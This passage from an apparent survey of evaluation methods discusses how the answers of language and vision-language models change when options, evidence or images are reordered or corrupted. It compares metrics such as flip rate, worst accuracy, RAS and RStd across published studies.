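A flip may also be sampling noise. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tried to measure how much of the flip rate comes from reordering. Their audit, FACET-PROBE, covers 18 multimodal models, 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials. It reorders answer options, short passages of evidence, ranked documents from a search, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images.

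For each question, Paruchuri and colleagues drew six orders at random and used the same six for every model. If a question had fewer than six possible orders, they repeated some. They translated answer letters back into the options they stood for and counted a flip if the six answers weren't all the same. For the mixed inputs, most answers were whole paragraphs, so they used a language model to judge whether the six were equivalent. They also dropped questions that refer to an image by its position, such as "the second image", since reordering the images can change the right answer.

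The table gives the flip rates in percent for three leading closed models and the mean of all 18.

| What was reordered | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Evidence passages | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Sets of images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Mixed text and images | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |
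| Mean of the five | 35 | 13 | 17 | 19 |

Mean flip rates across the 18 models range from 24% to 50%, and even Gemini-Pro 3.1, the most stable model, flipped on an average of 13.4% of questions. These rates count a question as flipped if any of its six calls gives a different answer, so they are higher than the share of individual calls that deviate. If every question had the same chance of an odd answer on each call, a 13.4% flip rate would mean that about 2.4% of calls deviated.

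The mean flip rate across the five kinds hides large differences within a model. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 17%, but its flip rate is 11% for ranked documents and 26% for mixed inputs. ChatGPT 5.5 has a similar mean of 19%, but it flipped on 26% of questions when the documents were reordered, more than twice as often as Opus. That 15-point gap is too large to be sampling error, since Paruchuri and colleagues put the margin of error at about 8 points either way for 150 questions. ChatGPT's 4-point advantage on answer options could well be sampling error.

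To find the noise floor, they also sent the original order six times and computed the flip rate across those identical calls. Subtracting it from the flip rate under reordering gives an estimate of the instability due to order. On MMLU-Pro's answer options, this difference was about 51% to 75% of the measured flip rate. The table below shows the two other datasets on which they ran the control cleanly, again in percent.

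| Dataset and model | Six different orders | Six identical calls |
|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA (sets of medical images), Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10 | 3 |
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Flash 3 | 14 | 10 |
| MedXpertQA (evidence passages), Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20 | 11 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Flash 3 | 21 | 15 |

For Gemini-Flash, repeating identical calls produced about 70% as many flips as reordering did on both datasets. The difference of 4 to 6 points is smaller than the margin of error, so it isn't clear from these data that order affected Gemini-Flash. For Gemini-Pro on the images, most of the flips seem to come from reordering.

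All of these calls used a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* relies on this decoding to remove sampling noise, so that any remaining variation must come from the wording. That assumption fails for models accessed through a company's interface, since the Gemini models changed 3% to 15% of their answers even when the wording and order stayed the same. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, identical calls varied more, and the extra variation from reordering the options fell from about 5 points to about 2.

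The control covers only the two Gemini models, so the flip rates for the other 16 have no matching floor. A separate check on the six closed models suggests that floors differ widely, so evaluators can't use Gemini's floor for another model. Across three identical calls, answers differed 6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, 29% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. The same check gives some evidence that order affects the answers of all six models. Taking the majority of three calls for each order should have removed much of the noise, but when Paruchuri and colleagues did this before comparing orders, no model's flip rate changed by more than 4 points.

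They also fitted an item-response model, a type of statistical model that testing agencies use to separate the ability of examinees from the difficulty of questions. The log-odds that model m succeeds on question i under the o-th sampled order are

α(i) × [θ(m) − β(i) − δ(o) − γ(i, o)]

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. δ, which Paruchuri and colleagues call systematic bias, is a shift that applies to every question in a dataset under the o-th order. γ is a random shift for one question under one order, and they measure ordering noise by its standard deviation. To study stability separately from correctness, they counted a response as a success if it matched the model's own most common answer to the question.

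Ordering noise was lowest for answer options (0.088), higher for sets of images (0.152) and highest for mixed inputs (0.265). The uncertainty ranges for options and images overlap, so the difference between them is tentative. The estimated bias was close to zero except for mixed inputs, where the language model's judgments may have inflated it.

Models may still have favourite positions despite this near-zero bias. Each question had its own random orders, so the third order of one question is unrelated to the third order of another. If a model always preferred the first option, the effect would be spread over all six orders and appear as noise. The noise estimate describes how an order shifts a question for all 18 models together, so it gives no separate score for each model, and it can't replace the missing controls.

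FACET-PROBE tested models available in May 2026, and newer ones seem to flip less, at least on easier questions. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 1.7% of its MMLU answers when Ok and colleagues repeated the test, and the rate was no higher when they reordered the options. That figure comes from comparing two calls. Over FACET-PROBE's six calls, it would correspond to a flip rate of about 5% if the changes were spread evenly over the questions, and less if a few questions accounted for most of them. When models are this stable, a flip rate without a same-order control shows almost nothing about the effect of order.

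### Scores that combine correctness with stability

Stable errors earn nothing if a question must be both stable and right to count. Goliakova and colleagues' worst accuracy does this by multiplying the correctness of a question's answers across all conditions, then averaging over questions:

worst accuracy = (1/N) × Σ over q of [a(q, 1) × a(q, 2) × … × a(q, M)]

One wrong answer makes the product zero. Goliakova and colleagues also found that worst accuracy on a few orders closely tracks the flip rate over all possible orders.

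Every question is either right in all conditions, wrong with the same answer in all conditions, or flipping. These shares add up to 1, so an evaluator who reports both worst accuracy and the any-flip rate can work out the share of stable errors:

stable errors = 1 − flip rate − worst accuracy

For the invented model this is 1 − 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which corresponds to the question about the planet with the shortest year. Neither score shows this alone, and the calculation works only if both scores cover the same conditions.

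CircularEval, the scoring rule Liu and colleagues use in MMBench, is worst accuracy over the rotations of the options. Questions with more options have more rotations to get right, so the rule is harsher on them. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each call would pass 81% of two-choice questions, 66% of four-choice questions and 48% of seven-choice questions.

*MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding Japanese comics, has questions with up to seven choices. For those with more than four, it adds a score that counts a question as right if the most common answer over the rotations is correct and not tied. If its errors were independent, the 90% model would pass more than 99% of seven-choice questions on this score. The majority score shows how often the model knows the answer once occasional slips are removed, while CircularEval shows how often a user could rely on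 the model whatever the order of the choices.

A score's name doesn't reliably show which of the two kinds it is. For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues report a "consistent accuracy" that requires a correct majority over 24 orders of the answer options. When a model judges which of two texts is better, the same name means the model is correct in both orders of the texts.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, extended the strict approach beyond option order. They took about 3,150 medical questions and gave each of 11 models seven versions of every question:

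- the standard version
- one with the correct option always at D
- one without option labels
- one with Roman numerals as labels
- one asking for the three incorrect options
- one with the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- one with no options at all

ReAcc is the share of questions answered correctly in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share answered the same way in all seven, right or wrong. GPT-5-mini had a mean accuracy of 84.4%, a ReCon of 62.8% and a ReAcc of 58.0%. The 4.8-point difference between ReCon and ReAcc is roughly the share of stable errors, meaning questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every version. The estimate is rough because a free-form answer that matches none of the options can count as correct but not as consistent. Stable errors were therefore rare, and most of the difference between mean accuracy and ReAcc came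 from questions the model answered correctly in only some versions.

Much of that difference comes from a single version, so the model may be less unstable than the difference suggests. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% when "None of the provided options" replaced the correct answer and between 80.8% and 90.6% on each of the other six versions. ReAcc can't be higher than the accuracy on the hardest version, so this version alone capped it at 64.1%. This version also changes the text of the right answer, and the one asking for incorrect options reverses the task, so failing either one doesn't necessarily show that a model is sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. ReAcc doesn't distinguish a model that fails only on "None of the provided options" from one that fails on a different version each time.

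Worst accuracy and CircularEval lose similar information. In the invented table, both give zero to the questions the model gets right zero times, once and twice. They also don't record which order failed, so a model that misses questions only when the right answer is at D can have the same score as one that misses them at random positions. RStd is designed to detect that difference.

None of these scores separates the effect of a perturbation from noise. If a model randomly gave a wrong answer 5% of the time on questions it knows, it would answer only about 70% of those questions correctly in all seven of ReMedQA's versions, even if the versions had no effect. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once, so they have no estimate of this noise to subtract. They describe the two scores as deliberately strict because medicine is high-stakes, and they plan softer ones that account for how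 many versions a model fails. They already report how many of the seven versions had a different result from the rest for each question, and for most inconsistent questions it was only one or two.

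## When the answer stays the same but its support changes

Accuracy, flip rates and consistency depend only on the option a model ranks highest, not on the rest of the option distribution (the probabilities the model assigns to all the options). Suppose a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for a clear picture, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a blurred version. If A is correct, the model is right both times, so the blur doesn't lower its accuracy or consistency. But A's lead over the runner-up has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 10, and a smaller disturbance could now produce a wrong answer.

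*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li et al., 2025) introduced the BENCH-C benchmark and the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to detect such changes.

### The benchmark and the score

The researchers started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six vision-language benchmarks, including MMBench. They corrupted each picture in 19 ways (types of blur, noise, weather, lighting change and digital artifact), at five severities each, and gave the results to three small models. For every question and corruption, they measured how much a model's answer varied over the five severities:

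G = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ π(k)²)

Here K is the number of options and π(k) is the share of the five answers that are option k. On a four-option question, if a model answers A at three severities and B at two, G is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. If it gives the same answer at all five, G is 0, even if that answer is wrong.

Only 1,750 questions produced some variation in all three models. Sui and colleagues ranked these by variation plus novelty (how much a question's picture and text differed from those already chosen) and kept the 849 that scored above the mean. Each has 95 corrupted versions, so BENCH-C contains 80,655 corrupted items. They tested 13 other models on these items, all with option scores they could read.

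An option distribution is a model's raw scores for the options, converted into probabilities that add up to 1. RAS compares the distribution p for the clean picture with the distribution for the corrupted picture in two respects.

**Entropy shift (ΔS)** is the change in how evenly the probability is spread. Normalized entropy is

S(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k) / log K

S is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. ΔS is S for the corrupted image minus S for the clean one, so a positive ΔS means the distribution is flatter for the corrupted image.

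**Alignment shift (ΔC)** is the change in C, the gap between the model's confidence and its correctness. C is 1 minus the top option's probability if that option is right, and the probability itself if it is wrong. ΔC is again the corrupted value minus the clean one, so a positive value means the gap has grown.

The two shifts combine into

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first product is an extra penalty when the gap grows and the distribution sharpens, as when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The last product reduces the credit for a smaller gap when the distribution also becomes flatter. RAS ranges from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

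In the blurred-picture example, entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.92 and C from 0.3 to 0.6. Neither penalty applies, so RAS is −0.3. If the blur had instead switched the model's answer to B, with probabilities of 0.8 for B, 0.1 for A and 0.05 for each other option, C would have risen to 0.8, entropy would have fallen to 0.51, and RAS would be −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.17 = −0.58.

### Four states behind one drop

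Sui and colleagues sort every pair of clean and corrupted pictures into states by whether the model was right on the clean picture and whether it was right on the corrupted one. The table gives their averages over about a million pairs. The last column is each state's share of the pairs multiplied by its mean RAS.

| Clean picture → corrupted picture | Share of pairs | Mean ΔS | Mean ΔC | Mean RAS | Contribution to overall RAS |
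|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.91% | +0.029 | +0.019 | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right → wrong | 12.04% | +0.106 | +0.679 | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong → right | 4.82% | +0.012 | −0.516 | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.23% | +0.012 | −0.006 | −0.021 | −0.009 |

Average accuracy fell 7.2 points, from 52.0% on clean versions to 44.7% on corrupted ones. This drop is the share of clean-corrupted pairs that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. In total, correctness changed in 16.9% of pairs. Consistency, measured here as the share of corrupted versions that get the same answer as the clean one, averaged 76%. The answer therefore changed in about 24% of pairs, including about 7% in which the model swapped one wrong option for another.

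Only the right-to-right row isolates the change that accuracy and consistency miss when a correct answer stays the same. In that row, ΔC is how much probability the correct option lost, an average of 1.9 points. Sui and colleagues call this "silent degradation", but it accounts for less than a tenth of the overall RAS of −0.080. Most of the score comes from right answers that turned wrong, which the accuracy drop already includes.

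As a result, RAS and the accuracy drop rank models almost identically. Across the 13 models, the published figures correlate at 0.97, and no model moves more than two places between the rankings. Sui and colleagues emphasise that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures (55.2%) and the worst RAS (−0.118). It also has the largest accuracy drop, 11.5 points, so an evaluator could see that it is fragile without the option distribution.

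RAS is more informative when split by whether the model was right on the clean picture. Gemma3's mean RAS was −0.234 on questions it first got right and +0.047 on those it first got wrong. Falcon2's means were both negative (−0.115 and −0.014). In five of the 13 models, all 95 combinations of corruption and severity lowered RAS on questions the model first got right and raised it on those it first got wrong. Falcon2 showed this pattern in only 4 of the 95.

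### What happens as severity rises

To see whether a correct answer lost at one severity comes back at another, Sui and colleagues collect 209,703 trajectories, each following one model's answers to one question under one corruption from severity 1 to severity 5. If the model got the question right on the clean picture, it can stay right throughout, have a transient loss (a wrong answer followed by a recovery) or have a persistent loss (wrong from the first failure through severity 5). The matching labels for questions it got wrong on the clean picture are always wrong, transient correction and persistent correction.

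Persistent losses were associated with a worse RAS than transient ones. In most models the distribution also flattened, which could serve as a warning. In Gemma3 it sharpened, so the model became more certain as it moved to a lasting wrong answer.

As corruption became more severe, the average RAS fell steadily on questions a model first got right and rose, by less, on questions it first got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret these gains as instability rather than real correction, and a simple calculation supports that interpretation. If severe corruption reduced a model to guessing among four options, a quarter of its wrong answers would become right and three-quarters of its right answers would become wrong. A question that starts out wrong can only stay wrong or improve, so any disturbance will produce some gains in that group, and a larger one will usually produce more.

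### Weaknesses of RAS

BENCH-C doesn't measure how often these failures occur in ordinary use, because its questions are the 21% of the original pool chosen for most reliably disrupting three small models' predictions and for adding variety. They also over-represent web pages, maps and charts. The selection depends on which small models are used. When Sui and colleagues removed one of the three and repeated the selection, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions were chosen again.

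The formula can also reward a model for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 with A correct, and corruption swaps the first two, so the model answers B. C falls from 0.65 to 0.35, the entropy doesn't change and RAS is +0.3. C falls in such cases whenever the top probabilities before and after add up to less than 1. This was probably uncommon in BENCH-C, where the mean ΔC of 0.679 for right-to-wrong pairs implies that the two top probabilities averaged 0.84. It would matter more with ten options or a less confident model.

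The Brier score penalizes this swap. With several options, it is usually the sum of squared differences between the option probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. It worsens from 0.57 to 0.77 in the swapped case, and from 0.12 to 0.50 in the blurred-picture case. It can still improve when a model loses a right answer, though less easily. If the probabilities went from 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.02, the model would switch from the correct answer, A, to B, but its Brier score would improve slightly, from 0.565 to 0.554. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, used the Brier score on French questions with missing accents, missing apostrophes or typing errors. With the heavier edits, six models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points of accuracy, but the Brier score worsened for all six.

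Both scores depend on the model's probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence may not be right 80% of the time. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was about 0.999 on nearly every question of one visual benchmark. A common correction called temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by the same constant, which changes the probabilities but not the answers. In the blurred-picture example, dividing by 2 would make the probability for A fall from 0.47 to 0.33 instead of from 0.7 to 0.4, and RAS would be −0.14 instead of −0.30. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their distributions only within one model. Their ranking of 13 models by RAS should carry little weight for the same reason.

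Calibration can also change with the input. In Yu and colleagues' data, one group of Qwen3-14B's answers had an average confidence of about 46% on both the original and the heavily edited text, but their accuracy was 51% on the original and 34% on the edited text.

Converting option scores into probabilities that add up to 1 also discards whatever probability the model gave to other words. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B prompts that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked it to pick one of five numbers to forecast how many readers would answer correctly. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token was a letter from the quoted question. The five numbers together usually had almost no probability, but rescaling them still produced an ordinary-looking distribution. Evaluators can check for this problem by reporting the total probability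 of the options before rescaling. For a model that reasons before answering, the first-token probabilities don't measure its final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes.

Many closed models don't provide option scores, but some interfaces give part of the distribution. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, which consistently included the answer letters. When scores aren't available, Sui and colleagues suggest asking each question many times at a temperature above 0 and using the share of answers that name each option as its score. On 100 questions with one corruption, this gave Qwen3-VL-Plus a RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from its actual scores. These averages are close, but estimates for single questions will be much rougher. With 20 answers, the estimate for an option whose true probability is 0.7 will typically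 be about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

### Whether weak support predicts failure

Lower support matters in practice if it makes a later failure more likely. Low margins predicted which answers flipped when the software changed in *Exact on Paper*, and several studies find the same for changes to the input. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers by margin, here the gap in probability between the top two options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest margins had the most answers become wrong after the text was edited. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave different answers in 72% of pairs of option orders when its margin was smallest and in none when it was largest. The paper notes that the relation is partly built in, since a small shift is enough to change an answer with a small margin.

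Answers with a large margin can still change, however. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that when questions were reworded, models lost 38.1% of the right answers they had given with low confidence and 18.5% of those given with high confidence. Confidence can also barely change when accuracy falls sharply. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, darkened 100 photographs of food until Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote dropped by less than 6 points. RAS would reflect the drop in accuracy because ΔC uses the correct answers, but a user watching only the model's confidence would miss it.

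BENCH-C's trajectories could directly test whether RAS gives early warning of failure. If it does, questions whose answers lose support at severity 2 without changing should fail more often at severity 3 than questions whose answers keep their support. Sui and colleagues instead report the average RAS for each type of trajectory, which describes failures only after they have happened.

### Changes inside the model

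In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked beyond outputs such as the option distribution to the hidden states of vision-language models, which are the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They made about 24 versions of each picture by shifting, cropping, resizing or rotating it, or by writing text such as "Answer is B" on it. On the benchmark SEEDBench, Qwen3-VL-2B changed its original answer on 7.9% of these versions, and at least one version changed the answer for 37.6% of pictures.

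Wani and colleagues measured internal drift as the cosine distance (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers) between the hidden states for the original and altered pictures. They then divided it by the average distance between unrelated pictures. Shifting a picture moved the hidden state by 4% of that average, rotating it by 9% and writing an answer on it by 78%. They conclude that a model can keep its answer while its internal representation moves almost as far as it would for a different picture.

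The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the smallest Qwen model and only one of five ways of reading the hidden state. In that method the model answers in its own words, so the hidden state partly reflects how the answer is phrased. When the model had to select one of the listed options, the same overlays produced a distance of 0.04 instead of 0.18. For Gemma-3-4B, the free-answer method gave 18% of the distance between unrelated pictures. Wani and colleagues also don't say that their averages exclude pictures whose answers changed, and the overlays changed the answer 19% of the time.

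Even large drift may be harmless. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically, for simplified networks without nonlinear steps, that hidden states can change while the network's outputs stay exactly the same. That result compares different versions of a network rather than different inputs to one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) is closer to the present case. It found that two rewrites of a question could both move a language model's hidden state a long way while only one changed the answer. Predicting which right answers would turn wrong required combining the original margin, the size of the shift and how strongly the model's later computation amplified it.

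There is some evidence that drift contributes to flips. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found the main directions in which hidden states moved when a slight change to a picture flipped an answer, then reduced movement along those directions whenever the model was nearly undecided about its next word. For Qwen3-VL-8B on physics questions with altered exposure, this restored 64.5% of the flipped answers but changed 12% of the stable ones. The best existing method did about as well, restoring 62.8% and changing 11%. Across all 18 combinations of model, question set and picture change, however, the new method beat the best existing one by an average of 2.8 points on a score that combines restoring flipped answers with preserving stable ones. Jung and colleagues also report that using these directions improved this balance.

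A stable answer can also mean that the model is making little use of the picture. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that corruption had larger effects inside vision-language models than on their responses, and attributed this to visual information not reaching the response well. Such a model would look robust, and a drift score would not distinguish it from one that used the picture and kept its answer despite the corruption. An evaluator could tell them apart by replacing the picture with a blank or unrelated one and checking whether the answer changes.

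## Scores for each answer position

A model can also favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. This raises the flip rate, but the flip rate doesn't show whether the correct answers the model misses share a position. An evaluator can check this by grouping questions by their correct letter and comparing accuracy across the groups.

### Recall, RStd and precision

Researchers call the accuracy within such a class the recall of its letter. With four letters, RStd is

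RStd = √{[(r_A − r̄)² + (r_B − r̄)² + (r_C − r̄)² + (r_D − r̄)²] / 4}

where r_A to r_D are the recalls and r̄ is their mean. A simpler score divides the lowest recall by the highest. Here are three invented models with the same average accuracy, in percent:

| Recall at A, B, C, D | Average | RStd | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95, 85, 75, 65 | 80 | 11.2 | 0.68 |
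| 86.5, 86.5, 86.5, 60.6 | 80 | 11.2 | 0.70 |

RStd separates the even model from the other two, but it has the same value for a steady decline from A to D and for a failure at D alone. There are only four recalls, so an evaluator can report them all. RStd also falls when accuracy falls. If every recall in the second row were halved, RStd would halve to 5.6, while the ratio would stay at 0.68.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced RStd as an alternative to counting how often a model picks each letter. Such a count depends on the answer key as well as the model. For example, *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. The system scored 84% on 50 questions and chose D on 22 of them. It made eight mistakes, so at least 14 of its D answers were right. If D was correct on exactly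 14 questions, all eight mistakes were wrong choices of D. If D was correct on 22, the system may have had no preference for D. *PageRecall* says the correct answers were plausibly spread almost evenly across the letters, which would mean the system strongly preferred D.

Precision for a letter is the share of the model's choices of that letter that are right. Suppose the model with recalls of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% at A, B, C and D answered 100 questions at each position and chose A whenever it missed a question at B, C or D. It would choose A 170 times and be right on 95 of them, a precision of 56%. High recall with low precision at A is a sign that the model falls back on A when it is unsure.

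Milder preferences barely affect precision, as a vision-language benchmark shows. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about realistic pictures in which one detail defies common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. Option D was always "The correct answer is not listed" and was never right. Each model got every question with the other three options in all six orders, so each of A, B and C was correct in 2,000 of the 6,000 prompts. The table gives results for four of the 23 models, in percent, with RStd calculated from the three recalls.

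| Model | Average accuracy | Recall at A, B, C | RStd | Precision at A, B, C | Right in all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.8 | 51.0, 40.5, 40.0 | 5.1 | 44.7, 46.2, 45.7 | 31.5 |
| o3 | 44.0 | 43.2, 44.4, 44.4 | 0.6 | 44.5, 45.3, 45.5 | 32.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.6 | 43.3, 43.0, 44.6 | 0.7 | 44.3, 43.9, 42.7 | 35.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.2 | 49.6, 30.5, 43.7 | 8.0 | 39.5, 43.4, 42.1 | 24.8 |

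GPT-4.1, o3 and InternVL3-78B have almost the same average accuracy, but only GPT-4.1 does much better when the right answer is at A. Dividing its number of right answers at each letter by its precision there gives about 2,280 choices of A and about 1,750 each of B and C. This preference for A doesn't show up in its precision, which is nearly the same across letters, because the extra choices of A were right often enough.

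GPT-4.1 and o3 also answer nearly the same share of questions correctly in all six orders, although GPT-4.1's RStd is about nine times as high. Most of o3's losses under reordering must therefore come from something other than a preference for one answer letter.

### Why the flip rate can stay level while RStd falls

RStd averages over questions before it compares positions, so errors that fall at different positions on different questions cancel. Suppose three models each answer four questions, with the correct option placed once at each letter:

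| What the model gets wrong | Average accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, with the same wrong answer in all four orders | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| Each question once, at a different position each time | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| Each question once, always when the correct option is at D | 75% | 100% | 43.3 |

When every question appears at every position, a low flip rate guarantees a low RStd. Ok and colleagues proved that the recalls at two positions can differ by no more than the flip rate. Since a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, RStd is at most half the flip rate. However, an RStd of zero is compatible with any flip rate.

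Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured both scores for GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They asked each question in every rotation of its options and computed the flip rate across all rotations. For RStd they pooled the rotations, so each four-option question counted once at each letter.

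They also compared ways of asking the questions. In direct answering, the model gives only a letter. In the reasoning version, it reasons briefly before answering. In the two-stage version, it answers in its own words without seeing the options, and a second call to the same model matches that answer to an option. The table gives some of the MMLU results, with accuracy and flip rate in percent and RStd in points.

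| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 84.47 | 22.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 81.84 | 20.26 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | 81.58 | 12.63 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 59.12 | 54.74 | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 65.61 | 53.25 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-stage | 59.39 | 49.38 | 8.81 |

Because every method answered the same questions, Hanna and Feng could use paired comparisons. For accuracy they used McNemar's test, which compares how many wrong answers a method corrects with how many right answers it makes wrong. Reasoning corrected 193 of Llama's answers and made 119 wrong, a gain that remained significant after they adjusted for running 36 tests. For flip rate and RStd, they resampled the questions at random 10,000 times and recomputed the differences. Llama's flip rate fell by 1.5 points, but the 95%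 interval for the change was −4.6 to +1.6, so the true change may be zero. RStd fell by 4.75 points, with an interval from −5.8 to −3.1.

This is partly because Llama's preference for certain positions caused only some of its flips. An RStd of 5.56 over four letters means the best and worst recalls were 11 to 16 points apart, while nearly 55% of questions flipped. Even so, removing the preference should have lowered the flip rate by more than 1.5 points.

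The rest is probably noise that reasoning added. Hanna and Feng sent 100 of the MMLU questions four times without changing the order. Llama gave the same answer all four times on 90 of them when answering directly, but on only 73 with reasoning. Subtracting these noise rates, about 10% and 27%, from the flip rates leaves roughly 45 points of flips due to order without reasoning and 26 with it. Both noise rates come from only 100 questions and the subtraction is crude, but it suggests that reasoning made Llama less sensitive to order. The flip rate hid this improvement because Llama's answers also varied more from run to run.

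Under the other methods, the flip rate and RStd didn't always change in the same direction. Two-stage prompting lowered both for GPT-4.1 mini and left its accuracy about the same. For Llama, it lowered the flip rate by 5.3 points but raised RStd by 3.3. Hanna and Feng accessed Llama through two different hosting routes for these methods and couldn't confirm that the routes were equivalent, so Llama's two-stage result is less certain than its reasoning result. On ARC-Challenge, where all four models were more accurate, direct answering gave lower flip rates (6% to 30%) and an RStd of at most 2.3.

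Reasoning sharply reduced Llama's RStd but left its flip rate almost unchanged, and more than half of its answers still changed with the order of the options. An evaluator who reported only one of these measures would miss either the improvement or the remaining sensitivity to order.

### When the questions at one position are harder

When RStd is computed from a single option order, each position is scored on a different set of questions. It measures a position preference only if these sets are equally hard, and *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that this requires randomly placed correct answers. Options such as "all of the above" violate this requirement because they usually come last. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions and appeared at D in 37 of them.

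Recall can differ between answer positions even when the scoring method can't favour any position. One such method shows the model the question with one option at a time and no letters, has the model score each option from 0 to 100, and picks the option with the highest score. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's recall was between 83.5% and 86.6% for questions with the correct answer at A, B or C, and 77.4% at D. Leaving out the 41 questions raised recall at D to 82.6%.

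This method exaggerates the problem, since a model can hardly judge "all of the above" without seeing the options above it. On the 78 questions that offered such an option, whether or not it was the correct answer, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8% with this method and 75.6% with ordinary direct answering. Chance also raises RStd. With about 285 questions at each letter and an accuracy near 80%, a model with no preference for any letter would still have an RStd of about 1.9 on average. The four models' values under this method were 2.3 to 3.6.

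Pooling the rotations removes differences in question difficulty between letters, because a hard question then lowers the recall at every letter equally. Each question takes one call per option instead of a single call. Rotation also works badly for questions with "all of the above", since some rotations put that option first, where it refers to nothing. An evaluator can drop those questions, as Paruchuri and colleagues did with questions that referred to an image by its position.

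Li and colleagues also avoid the confound, because they measure the gap between the best and worst letters using the same MMLU questions at every letter. The gap can depend heavily on the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B, while its largest gap without examples was 15.3 points. The same examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 points to 10.1. With step-by-step prompts and no examples, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap in Chinese was only 2.2 points, so the language alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's result. An RStd or a gap therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and language, and a low value in English is weak evidence about other languages.

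### Letters, places and hard questions

In most tests, the option labelled A is also listed first. The system in *PageRecall* might have preferred the letter D or the last position, and testing only one label order can't show which. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, separated the two by also listing the labels in reverse, so that the first option was labelled D and the last A.

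Their questions ask which description fits a picture, such as one of a bird or a car. The three wrong descriptions come from unrelated things in the easy version, from the same domain in the medium version and from close lookalikes in the hard version. Each letter is correct equally often. On easy bird questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose each letter about as often as it was correct. On hard bird questions that left out the birds' names, it chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct, whether A was listed first or last, so it preferred the letter rather than its position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's choices on hard questions depended on both the letter and its position. InternVL2.5-8B chose letters at close to the rates at which they were correct, with only a moderate preference for A.

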